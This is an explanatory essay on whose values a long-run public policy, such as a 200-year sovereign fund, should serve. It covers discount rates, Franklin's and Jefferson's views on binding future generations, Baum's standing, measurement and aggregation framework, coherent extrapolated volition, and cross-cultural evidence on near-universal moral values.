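# Whose values a long-run policy should serve, and which moral claims are near-universal

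## Why long-run decisions depend on values

A long-run policy is a decision by a government or other institution whose effects will fall largely on people not yet alive. Examples include constitutions, climate treaties, nuclear waste stores and public savings funds. No fixed threshold separates the long run from the short. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) start the "far future" around 100 years after the decision, and remark that pundits who take a long view usually mean the next five or ten years.

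The people who set a long-run policy have to make a value commitment, which is a decision that the policy will promote or protect certain things and keep doing so. They bring different value systems to that decision. A value system is a person's or group's views on what is good or right, together with the weight given to each. Two citizens may both care about liberty and about relieving poverty but still disagree over budgets because they weigh the two differently.

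Even a policy of doing nothing involves a choice about values. Norway considered such a policy for the fund that invests the state's oil revenue abroad, once called the Petroleum Fund and now the Government Pension Fund Global. In the Norwegian government's report *The Petroleum Fund*, the committee that proposed ethical guidelines noted that the fund had made little use of the votes that come with its shares. It concluded that inaction is also an ethical choice and can have as much effect as acting.

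Even a fund that only tries to grow depends on value judgments. Later generations can spend the money on whatever they turn out to care about, but somebody still has to decide how much each generation may spend, and money in the year 2200 will not buy back an extinct species or a dead language. *Må komme alle til gode* (Skurdal 2026), a leader in the newspaper Klassekampen, quotes Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, as writing that the aim is to maximise the welfare of the Norwegian people, now and in the future, and not the wealth of the state. That aim is also a value commitment, and a contestable one, since it mentions only Norwegians.

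### A fund for 200 years

Suppose a parliament has $100 billion from a mineral windfall and must write the charter of a public fund meant to last 200 years. The parliament must decide whom the fund will benefit, what it will pay for, how much it will pay out each year, which investments its managers must refuse, and who may change any of these rules.

Even the yearly payout, which looks like the most technical item, depends on values. If the fund earns 3 percent a year after inflation and the managers spend the whole return, the public gets $3 billion every year and the fund stays at $100 billion. If they spend one percentage point and reinvest the other two, the public gets $1 billion in the first year, but the fund grows to about $5.2 trillion by the end and by then pays out about $52 billion a year. The second rule gives people less for roughly the first 55 years and more in every year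 after that. Most of the adults who elected the parliament would be dead before it made up for the lower early payouts. An accountant can calculate the payouts under both rules, but the choice between them depends on how much the parliament cares about each group of recipients.

### What makes the choice harder than ordinary politics

Most of the people who will live under the fund's charter cannot complain, sue or vote against the government, as people who lose from a new road can. In a country with a steady population and lives of about 80 years, two and a half people are born over 200 years for every person alive at the start, so about five in seven of the people the charter affects over that period do not yet exist when parliament votes. The Norwegian government's committee saw the same problem with the oil fund, since many of the people for whom the state manages it cannot choose its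 manager. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, add that future people cannot press their interests through markets either.

The imbalance grows with the time horizon. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that there will be 10^14 future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, or about 10,000 for each person now alive. Schmidt and Barrett advise treating such numbers very skeptically. The parliament does not need them to see the imbalance, since the people of the next two centuries alone outnumber its voters.

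Time also magnifies small differences in weighting. Governments usually compare costs and benefits at different dates by discounting, which Graham, writing on US regulation, describes as converting future amounts to present value. The social discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a government reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. For a harm H that will occur in t years, and a rate r, the formula is

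present value = H / (1 + r)^t

The result is the most that a government using that rate would pay today to prevent the harm. For a harm of $1 million it gives these figures:

| Discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $905,000 | $137,000 |
| 2% | $820,000 | $19,000 |
| 3% | $744,000 | $2,700 |
| 7% | $508,000 | $1.33 |

Choosing the highest discount rate instead of the lowest changes the answer by less than a factor of two over ten years, but by a factor of about 100,000 over 200 years. Over 200 years, raising the rate by one percentage point, from 1 to 2 percent or from 2 to 3, cuts the weight given to the future harm by about six-sevenths.

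All four rates are close to ones in official use. Until 2003, the US budget office told agencies to use 7 percent, as Graham recounts, and its 2003 guidance told them to use both 7 and 3 percent. In November 2023 it changed the default to 2 percent, with rates for distant effects falling to 1.1 percent by 2164, according to the National Law Review. A White House executive order (2025) then told the office to revoke the new guidance and reinstate the 2003 version. In under fifteen months, the present value of a million-dollar harm two centuries away fell from more than $19,000 to either $2,700 or $1.33, depending on whether the rate is 3 or 7 percent. Neither the 2023 change nor its reversal required any new finding about the harm.

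Few real policies change in value quite so much, because most also have effects that arrive sooner. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, cite a US government estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide that fell by a factor of seven when officials raised the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent. They also cite a US National Academy of Sciences report that found that the best climate policy depends as much on the discount rate as on the scientific uncertainty about climate impacts.

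The small numbers in the table can be reasonably defended. If a government can earn 7 percent a year for 200 years, it can set aside $1.33 now and pay the victims $1 million when the harm occurs, so spending more than that on prevention would be a waste. This works only if the investment survives and someone in 200 years pays the money to the right people.

There is some experience on both points. In *Franklin's Will*, the American printer and statesman Benjamin Franklin set up a fund much like the imagined one. In a codicil of 1789 he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for 200 years. The managers were to lend it at 5 percent to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship in the town and could find two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan. Franklin had learned a manual trade, two friends had lent him the money to start his business, and he thought that good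 apprentices were the most likely to become good citizens. He expected each gift to reach £131,000 after a century. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and keep lending the rest, which he expected to reach £4,061,000 after the second century. He left the money after that to the cities and states, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

By 1991 the two trusts together held $6.5 million, compared with the $36 million that Franklin's forecast implied. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's Legacy of Virtue*, found that the managers in both cities had failed to keep lending to individuals, and that courts had stepped in to stop abuses. The two trusts started with the same sum and the same instructions, but Boston's accounted for most of the total, with about $4.5 million in 1990 according to Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?*

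Franklin's instructions bound people long after his death, but the ones that lasted were not always those he cared about most. His gift to Boston was meant mainly for loans to young tradesmen, and he entrusted it to the town's selectmen and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* describes how the city went to court in 1902 to learn who was in charge of the money. The court held that the aldermen had not inherited the selectmen's role, but that the three ministers were still managers, 113 years after Franklin died. The lending did not last, and in 1908 a technical school opened in a building paid for with money from the fund's first hundred years.

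Schmidt and Barrett argue more generally that early choices tend to last, because institutions that work tend to reproduce themselves and past decisions narrow later ones, which social scientists call path dependence. Their plainest example is the US Constitution, which still constrains what Americans can decide. The extreme case is lock-in, where people can no longer change the values chosen by those before them.

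### Facts, values, preferences and interests

Not every quarrel over the fund will be about values. One way to sort them is to imagine that both sides agree on every fact, including every forecast. If they would then agree on what to do, the dispute was factual. If they would still disagree, at least part of it was about values. (Whether one side would then be mistaken is a separate question.)

The survey by Nesje and colleagues, which asked economists and philosophers about discounting over at least 100 years, includes disputes about both facts and values. One economist expected 2 percent growth to continue for the coming century, while a philosopher who feared severe climate change guessed at anything from plus 2 to minus 2 percent. Time will show which of them was closer. Growth figures cannot settle a second dispute, in which another philosopher held that time has no moral significance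 in itself and a colleague replied, in effect, that people may, and sometimes must, give more weight to those nearer and dearer to them. Nesje and colleagues trace the disagreement between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over the urgency of climate action largely to a split over values, namely how far the discount rate should reflect justice between generations and how far it should reflect market interest rates.

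In practice, questions of fact and questions of value are mixed together. In October 2026 an expert committee proposed that Norway's fund be allowed to invest again in some makers of nuclear weapons, provided they are based in allied states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The committee cited the worsening security situation and the importance of NATO's deterrent, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) described the reaction as "swift and furious". Whether deterrence makes war less likely is a factual question, though a very hard one. But a critic who thinks nobody should earn money from such weapons could accept the committee's whole account of European security and still object.

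The earlier Norwegian committee had considered a disagreement that depended more purely on values, since both sides could accept the same facts. Buying a company's shares seldom has any direct effect on what the company can do. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences will therefore find little complicity in owning them, even when the company behaves atrociously, while someone who believes there are wrongs one must not assist will find a great deal. The committee compared owning such shares to holding the door for a bank robber who would easily have got out without help.

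Values also differ from preferences and interests. A preference is a ranking of options by what a person would choose, and it may rest on taste, habit or a mistake. An interest is whatever makes a person's life go better, even if they do not want it or have never heard of it. A value is a judgement about what is good or right that a person would apply to others and defend with reasons. In the imagined country, a pensioner's preference, interest and value would each support a different charter. She might prefer a large payout this year, have an interest in a costly clean-up of the water supply that she knows nothing about, and believe that no generation should consume more than its share.

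The difference matters most for people who do not exist yet. Some of their interests are easy to predict, since they will need water and suffer from disease, but their preferences and values are mostly unknown. The Norwegian committee gave its uncertainty about future generations' ethical views as one reason to look for principles in Norwegian policy that had stayed consistent over time.

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Nesje and colleagues note that this helps give economics its reputation as value-free. That reputation is hard to sustain in long-run policy. Broughel (2023), in a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, criticised the US budget office for deriving its 3 percent discount rate from market data, because this made an ethical question about the future look like a scientific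 one. The criticism does not depend on the group's politics. Market interest rates reflect the choices of people who borrow and lend today, and using them to weight other people's losses in 200 years is a value judgement that officials should be ready to defend as one.

### The order of the steps

The parliament must first decide who has standing, meaning whose values or interests count when a policy is chosen. It might give standing only to citizens, or also to foreigners, people not yet born and perhaps animals. It can then find out what people agree on, as far as anyone can ask them. Some of their shared views may be near-universal claims, which are moral claims that almost every value system accepts by a stated test of acceptance. People need not accept a claim for the same reasons. The Norwegian committee sought this kind of agreement on principles, called an overlapping consensus, and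 used theft as its example. A Christian may condemn stealing out of duty, and a utilitarian because a society of thieves would be less happy.

Next the parliament can look for robust policy conclusions, which hold under many value systems, and write those into the charter first. For questions they don't settle, such as the split between early and late recipients, it can combine the rival views into one figure, as governments do when they take expert advice on the discount rate, or let the holders of those views bargain. It could also adopt a narrow theory, which recognises one or a few goods and ranks every outcome by them alone. Members who feel moral uncertainty, meaning they are unsure which moral theory is right and not just what the facts are, will want to know what would be lost if they chose the wrong one. Finally, the parliament decides in the amendment clause how hard it should be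 for its successors to overrule it.

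## Deciding whose values count

Before the imagined parliament can ask what people value, it has to decide whom to ask. The obvious choice is today's citizens, with the values they hold now. The parliament could instead try to work out what those citizens would value after learning more and thinking longer, or what the citizens of the next two centuries will value. The charter will also affect infants and animals, who cannot state a view. Or the parliament could consult nobody and base the charter on the moral theory it believes to be correct.

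### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the problem into three decisions that officials must make: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement), and how to combine their values into one result (aggregation). Baum writes for designers who want an AI system to follow society's values, but points out that the same decisions arise wherever a group bases a choice on its members' views. Society has no single set of values until somebody makes these decisions, and different decisions can produce very different results.

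Officials cannot avoid the problem by letting the public make all three decisions, because the public would have to vote under some rule, and somebody must choose the first voters. Baum notes that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

People's values are hard to measure because people are inconsistent. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. Researchers could easily record how she drives or ask her how she ought to drive, but each method has some claim to reveal her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The yearly discount rates ranged from minus 6 percent, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes later gains worth nothing. Some studies covered money and others health, but much of the spread seems to come from how the researchers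 measured the rates.

Even with perfect measurements, aggregation can fail. Suppose three equal parties in the parliament rank three uses for the fund's payout:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | Pensions | Schools | Flood defences |
| Party 2 | Schools | Flood defences | Pensions |
| Party 3 | Flood defences | Pensions | Schools |

Suppose that in a three-party parliament, two parties prefer pensions to schools, two prefer schools to flood defences, and two prefer flood defences to pensions. Whatever the parliament picks, a majority would rather have something else. The French theorist Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Baum suggests that the parliament might escape it by asking how strongly each party feels. But it would then need a way to compare strength of feeling between people, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade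 off against anything else.

### The case for the living

Living citizens can say what they want and vote out a government that ignores them. Anyone who represents a citizen of the year 2150 today has to guess what that person will want, and that person can't correct a wrong guess. Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 thought it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of present members of the body politic. Under Marglin's rule, later people may still benefit, since the living may care about their grandchildren, but only as much as the living choose.

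Jefferson made a more radical defence of the living in the same year as Franklin's codicil. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, he argued that one generation has no right to bind another, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and take what it yields without using it up. If a man could load his land with debts that outlasted him, he could consume in one lifetime what the land would yield over several, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of a whole nation.

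Jefferson used the French naturalist Buffon's mortality table to work out how long a nation's promises could bind. He calculated that half of the adults alive on a given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every public debt, law and constitution expires after that time, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right". In the imagined country, where people live to about 80, half of those over 21 would be dead after about 30 years, so by his reasoning a 200-year charter would need six renewals. Jefferson also applied the principle to land left in perpetuity to hospitals and colleges, so on his view Boston could have rewritten Franklin's instructions within twenty years of Franklin's death.

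Jefferson argued that the power to repeal laws does not leave later generations as free as they would be if laws expired. Repeal would be as good as expiry, he wrote, only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, and factions, bribery and unequal representation prevent this under every real form of government. Unless it expires, a bad law can therefore survive long after most people have turned against it.

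In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that the living have a title only to the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements have an obligation in return, which they can meet only by carrying out the wishes of the dead. He added that some debts also benefit the unborn, such as those incurred to repel an invasion whose effects would have lasted for generations. His test was whether the burdens one generation leaves exceed the benefits it passes on. He also worried that if all laws lapsed on a known date, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over the new terms. He argued that people born under old laws must obey them because they have tacitly assented, which he inferred from the absence of open dissent.

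Madison's test suits the fund well, because the charter would give later citizens $100 billion along with its conditions. But the money came from selling minerals, and it is doubtful that the usufruct principle lets one generation sell minerals and keep the proceeds. The principle is most naturally read as letting the living spend the fund's earnings but not the $100 billion itself. So even the strongest defence of the living gives them less than full ownership.

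### The people who are absent

The argument from consent also supports counting people who cannot yet give it. Baum describes the underlying intuition as the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and most of the people the charter will affect over 200 years are not yet born. Tacit assent does not help much here, because silence may indicate agreement only when a person is able to object, and unborn people are not.

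Only people alive now get a vote on long-run policy, because they were born first. Meyer (2008), in *Intergenerational Justice*, notes that people in the remote future do not have even the potential to exercise power over people alive now. That makes them easy for governments to ignore, but does not justify ignoring them. A more principled reason for leaving them out is that nobody can say who they are. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that an injustice requires "some assignable person who is wronged". Barry (1999), in *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, objected that this would make it impossible to treat future generations unjustly. The objection is a good one, because a company that buries leaking drums of poison under a field wrongs whoever drinks the water in 2150, even if it cannot know who they will be.

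Giving future people standing doesn't settle how much weight they should get. If everyone affected over 200 years had one vote, with proxies voting for the unborn, the proxies would outvote the living by five to two. Over a thousand years, the votes of the living would hardly matter. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a discussion of a related objection to simply adding up benefits across generations, which is that the earliest people, who may well be the poorest, would have a strict duty to sacrifice for people who will be far better off whatever happens. A parliament that accepts this objection can give future people weight and still limit what it asks of the living on their behalf.

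Some living beings cannot speak for themselves either. According to Baum, about a quarter of humanity is under 15, but leaving children out may do little harm as long as their parents are counted, because parents invest so much in them. Livestock have no such advocates, and Baum compares their treatment on factory farms to an atrocity. Officials could appoint proxies to represent animals or future people, as proxies represent absent shareholders, but they would have to choose the proxies and trust them not to simply report their own opinions.

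Distinguishing values from interests makes this easier. A cow has an interest in avoiding pain, and a vet can say a good deal about that. It has no opinion on the charter, and asking a human to imagine one adds nothing. For beings without measurable values, standing can mean that officials must count their interests.

### Leaving capacity and freedom

Nobody knows what future citizens will value. The economist Robert Solow and the philosopher Brian Barry both concluded that people today owe them general capacity rather than any particular set of goods. In his 1992 lecture *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, Solow argued that if "sustainability" means anything, it must be a duty to preserve productive capacity for the indefinite future. A country may then use up its oil or copper, provided it replaces them with something that maintains its ability to produce.

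Barry started from equality, arguing that people should not be worse off because of circumstances for which they are not responsible. Nobody is responsible for their date of birth, so it would be unjust to leave later people fewer opportunities than people have today. On his account, the opportunity to lead a good life must last. This standard is harder to meet with money than Solow's. A factory and a wetland may have the same market price, but if a good life includes things that only the wetland provides, the factory does not replace it. Solow's standard is easier to audit, because economists can measure stocks of capital better than they can measure good lives.

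Both views imply that the fund's $100 billion replaces the minerals and should not shrink unless something equally useful replaces it. Neither view requires the parliament to let the fund grow to $5 trillion. Schools and clean water also add to capacity, so if officials spend the yearly $3 billion on them, later citizens may inherit more capacity with a fund that never grew than with a much larger fund and bad schools.

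Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, uses freedom in place of Solow's productive capacity, and by freedom he means the options people actually have. On his view, people are free to do something only if they are able to do it, so a generation with no laws against fishing but no fish left is not free to fish. He borrows an analogy with money from the philosopher Ian Carter. People want money for things they already plan to buy, and also to meet wants they cannot yet predict. Options have the same "non-specific" value because they are useful to people whose aims nobody knows.

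Schmidt gives several reasons for thinking that options matter, and some become stronger over long periods. People's tastes and values change during their lives, usually more than they expect, and societies have changed much faster in the last two hundred years than before, so later citizens will probably want to live very differently. People also learn from each other's experiments in how to live, and an experiment that requires sacrifices has more time to prove worthwhile if many generations can use what it taught. Finally, those who are unsure which moral view is right have a reason not to force one on others.

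This argument has also figured in a court ruling. Schmidt recounts that Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against the government's climate legislation in 2021 because it shifted too much of the work of cutting emissions into the future. The court held that the constitution protects freedom over time, so the state may not preserve people's options today by leaving later citizens with very few.

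Freedom has two weaknesses as a guide to long-run policy. Most measures of overall freedom count the quality of options as well as their number, and Schmidt assumes that we can grade options by some plausible standard of value. A parliament that preserves good options for later citizens must therefore judge, to some extent, what is good. His paper also sets animals aside. Future people with many more options might farm animals more cruelly than anyone does now, and a charter that aimed only at human freedom would count the option to do so as a gain. Schmidt considers two ways to distribute freedom. One adds up everyone's freedom but gives extra weight to gains for those who have least, and the other guarantees each person a sufficient amount. The second is easier to write into a charter, for example as a rule that payouts must stop if the fund falls below a set size.

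### Why later approval cannot settle the matter

The values of the citizens of 2200 will depend partly on which charter the parliament adopts. This is a problem for choosing whichever charter those citizens will approve of, even if the parliament could predict what they will value.

Imagine that the fund can either keep a group of hill villages and their dialect alive or move the villagers to a new city on the coast. If it supports the villages, children will grow up speaking the dialect, and in 2200 their descendants may be grateful that nobody moved them. If it builds the city, the descendants will speak the national language, work in offices and be grateful that their ancestors got out of the hills. Each charter will then have the approval of the people who live under it. Write V(p) for the values of the people who will live under policy p. The proposed test is

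choose p if V(p) approves of p

Since p appears on both sides, several policies can pass at once, as the villages and the city both do. Comparing the two does not help, because each group of descendants prefers its own ancestors' choice. In a less happy country, both groups might resent what their ancestors did, and then no policy would pass.

The charter also helps decide who will exist. People who move to the city will meet different partners and have different children than they would have had in the hills. If they stayed in the villages, other people would be born instead of the city's descendants. Those descendants may be glad that the parliament built the city simply because they are glad to be alive, so their approval is weak evidence of whether building it was right.

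A policy can also create its own approval by changing who belongs to a society or what they value. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, gives the extreme case: someone kills everyone with rival views, and the survivors' values then really do support the killer's. Forced assimilation has the same effect without killing anyone, and policies that encourage some groups to have more children than others can achieve it more gently. A summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) lists fertility policy next to genocide as a way to alter the form of a society. Baum also cites earlier work on poor people who adapt to their poverty by wanting less. Good education changes what people value too, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it wrong. Telling good influences from bad ones requires an ethical standard, and Baum argues that this standard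 cannot come from society's combined values, because the influences change those values.

Later opinion can still count as evidence. If people grow up under a charter and condemn it despite every encouragement to like it, that is a strong sign that something is wrong with it. Their approval is weaker evidence, though it is stronger if they know how people live elsewhere and can criticise the charter without punishment. This is another reason to leave later citizens real options, since approval shows very little when people have no alternative.

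### What people would value after more thought

One way out of the circle is to count only the changes in values that better information and reasoning would bring about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* argues for this by asking what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had had to fix the goals of a powerful machine. If they had written in their own values, the machine would have promoted glorious death in battle. Telling it to predict and adopt the values of people a thousand years later would have been no better, because the machine would itself influence those people and values can drift for bad reasons. It is more promising to ask how the Greeks' views would have changed if they had known more facts, heard more arguments and understood themselves better.

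Idealised values are the values people would hold if they were better informed and had reflected for longer. Philosophers have used them in different ways. According to ideal-observer theories, an act is right if an observer who knew all the relevant facts, favoured nobody and reasoned consistently would approve of it. The American philosopher Roderick Firth set out the best-known version in 1952. Ideal-adviser theories replace the impartial observer with a better-informed version of the person concerned, so the answers can differ from person to person.

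In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) makes the most ambitious proposal, which he intended as the goal of a superintelligent AI. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B but hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him. "Extrapolating" Fred's volition means working out what he would ask for if he knew better. For humanity, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, though a strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 percent.

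Yudkowsky wanted the machine to require much more agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to rule one out. He also trusted an extrapolation less the further it went beyond what people now could understand. If people's distant, wiser selves would greatly value cheesecake for reasons nobody can follow today, that may not be a good reason to fill the world with cheesecake, but it probably is one not to destroy all the cheesecakes. The same asymmetry would suit the fund. A charter can forbid a few things that informed people would very likely regret, such as poisoning the groundwater, without claiming to know how they would want to live.

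The best argument for idealised values is that people who disagree about the answer may still agree on the method. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but accept the same experiment as a way to measure it. A socialist and a conservative could both prefer a charter that follows what citizens would think after hearing all the arguments, because each expects those citizens to agree with them. Whether reflection would bring the two to agree is an open question.

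But the method already depends on value judgments. Baum asks whether the imagined reflection should take place alone or in a group. Yudkowsky chose a group, partly because social life contains forces "contributing to niceness", which is a moral reason for a procedural choice. Baum replies that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people who worked largely alone. Somebody must also decide how long the reflection lasts and what to do with contradictions that survive it. A commenter on the Arbital page cites an objection by a philosopher named Sobel that a perfected adviser might recommend death, because the original person would despair on seeing how poor their life was compared with a perfect one. The commenter would limit the adviser to knowledge and skills that the original could have acquired with enough time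 and resources, which may be sensible but is also a judgment about which improvements count.

Reflection can also lead to conclusions that most people would hate. Baum cites the philosopher David Benatar, who after careful thought concluded that having children is wrong, a view that would end humanity if everyone acted on it. Baum takes this as a case where thinking made someone's values worse. But to call Benatar's conclusion worse, Baum has to rely on ordinary moral opinion, which idealisation is meant to correct. The example still shows that supporters of idealisation need a reason to trust the procedure when it contradicts almost everyone.

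Another choice is whose reflection to start from. Arbital proposes extrapolating only the people alive now. It argues that if animals or the dead ought to count, the idealised living will see this and include them, whereas including animals from the start could make a mistake permanent. It also gives a more political reason, that animals and dead people cannot withdraw their support from the project. In case 90 percent of people would, even after reflection, be happy to create artificial people and hurt them, Arbital proposes letting the system's builders veto the result, then making a second attempt that leaves out the parts of people's reasoning that would disregard everyone else. Such safeguards give up some of the procedure's neutrality to avoid a terrible result. A reader commenting on the page lists rival starting points, including every human who has ever lived, people weighted by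 their present influence, and future generations, and doubts that any of them is the obvious one.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this in 2004, writing that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He hoped the first procedure would only need to be good enough, because it could then identify the procedure people would prefer and replace itself with that one. He also accepted that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, and did not mind as long as the result was a nice place to live. This raises the same problem as the villages and the city, because each outcome is best by its own standard and someone needs an independent idea of a nice place to live to judge them.

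A parliament has no machine that can work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and Yudkowsky warned against human imitations of one. People are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering for others' own good. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle what they want, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow their deeper wishes while they protest. Parliament can safely look past voters' stated wishes only to correct plain mistakes of fact. If voters reject a clean-up because they do not know that their water is polluted, officials should tell them and ask again.

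### Following a theory instead of people

The parliament might decide that no survey can show what is right. Baum calls the alternative a "predetermined" ethical view, because its supporters fix it before looking at anyone's opinions. Examples are maximising the welfare of all sentient beings and maximising the health of ecosystems.

There are serious arguments for this option, though it sounds undemocratic. Majorities have approved of terrible things, and someone who believes that slavery was wrong in 1800 does not think it became wrong when opinion changed. A fixed theory also avoids the circularity problem, because killing or re-educating people who disagree with it does not change its conclusions. Some common arguments for consulting the public also depend on such a theory without saying so. As Baum observes, anyone who wants to ask many people because crowds reach better decisions already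 has a standard of "better" that did not come from the crowd.

Even if a moral theory is correct, some group of members has to choose it for the charter, and Baum concludes that those who choose are in effect the only people with standing. Choosing a theory also leaves hard questions open. Utilitarians who want to maximise welfare must still decide whether to count animals and future people, and how to compare a large population with a smaller, happier one. Members who divide their confidence among several theories would also have to decide how much weight to give each.

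### What each choice would do to the fund

The candidates for standing lead to different charters, though not always in the ways one might expect.

| Who has standing | How officials would learn what counts | Likely effect on the charter |
|---|---|---|
| Living citizens as they are | Elections and surveys | Higher early payouts, less whatever people wish to leave their descendants |
| Living citizens with idealised values | Informing people and asking again | Fewer choices based on factual mistakes |
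| Future citizens | Proxies and forecasts of basic needs | A protected fund, with few fixed rules on spending |
| Infants and animals | Evidence about health and pain | Bans on some investments and projects |
| Nobody, because a theory decides | Argument among members | Depends on the theory |

Parliament can choose more than one row. The living can vote on matters that affect their own lives and on which their values are known, such as how to divide this year's $3 billion between pensions and schools. Future citizens can't vote, but a rule that preserves the fund's value protects their interests without anyone having to guess their opinions. This rule prevents the living from spending the capital, but it doesn't oblige them to save for descendants who may be richer. A rule that bars the managers from investing in the cruellest farms can give animals similar protection.

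This arrangement is easier to defend than any single row, because it requires officials to find out only what they reasonably can about each group. It is not neutral, though, and a member who thinks that animals do not matter will object to the last rule, while one who believes in animal rights will find it far too weak. The parliament cannot refer this dispute to the people with standing, because the dispute is about who has standing. The members will have to settle it by their own judgement and give their reasons in public.

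## What surveys and ethnographies show about shared values

Once the parliament has decided whose values count, it can learn a good deal about what living people value. Anthropologists have described the moral rules of hundreds of societies, and survey researchers have put the same questions to people in dozens of countries. The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because people can approve of the same value but rank it differently against others. The anthropologists' records suggest that people nearly everywhere approve of the same few kinds of behaviour, while the surveys show that nations disagree, on some questions more than they did forty years ago.

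### Seven kinds of behaviour in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested whether people in every culture consider certain kinds of behaviour good. They started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes several such problems. From these they predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven behaviours: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating (both returning favours and taking revenge), being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

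Their evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies. They used a sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world, which the archive's compilers had chosen to be as independent of one another as possible. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language lived there for more than a year. A search for passages on ethics and norms found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources dating from 1704 to 2009.

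Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant, and the three settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 962 moral judgements in 761 paragraphs. In 961 of those judgements (99.9 percent), people approved of the behaviour.

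The one exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admire open theft because it shows the thief is dominant and unafraid. In seven other passages, the people of Chuuk approve of respect for property. Curry and colleagues therefore interpret the exception as a case where admiration for toughness outweighed respect for property, and count no society as a counterexample.

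| Behaviour | Societies with evidence (of 60) | Passages in favour | Passages against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 | 1 |
| Helping kin | 47 | 214 | 0 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 | 0 |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 151 | 0 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 | 0 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 | 0 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 | 17 | 0 |

Gaps in the first column are weak evidence that a value is missing. Societies with more text in the archive tended to show more of the seven values (correlation 0.43), which suggests that many gaps are due to incomplete records. The coders found all seven values among the Hokkien of Taiwan and only one among the Somali, but this doesn't show that the Somali lack the other six.

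Curry and colleagues' evidence that fairness is universal consists of 17 passages, selected under a disputed definition. They counted a passage only if dividing something had settled or prevented a dispute. They left out the many passages that praised sharing in general, because they often could not tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or strangers. The third coder had at first counted 148 such cases as fairness. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the coders initially scored 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for fairness.

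The figure of 99.9 percent also partly reflects the coding rules. A mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough for a coder to record approval, though an ethnographer's word "loyalty" already implies some approval. The coders found no society that despised courage or condemned people for helping their relatives. This is better evidence than the percentage, because such a society would have been hard to miss in 600,000 words.

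Researchers have since used computers to extend the work to another 196 societies, for a total of 256. They built a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven values, searched the archive's accounts of morality for those words, and checked the results against the earlier hand coding. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. Counting words can cover far more text than three readers can, but it is a cruder way to learn what people meant.

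Older studies that used other methods reached similar conclusions. Curry and colleagues cite one study of ten small societies, four of them Inuit. All ten approved of helping kin and condemned stealing, but only five condemned cheating. Other researchers read the ancient texts of eight traditions, from Confucianism to Islam, and found six recurring virtues: courage, justice, humanity, temperance, wisdom and transcendence.

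### What the critics disputed

The journal *Current Anthropology* published four comments with the article, along with a reply by Curry and colleagues. Herbert Gintis welcomed the results as support for his own work on the evolution of cooperation. The other three comments were more critical, but none cited a society that condemns any of the seven behaviours.

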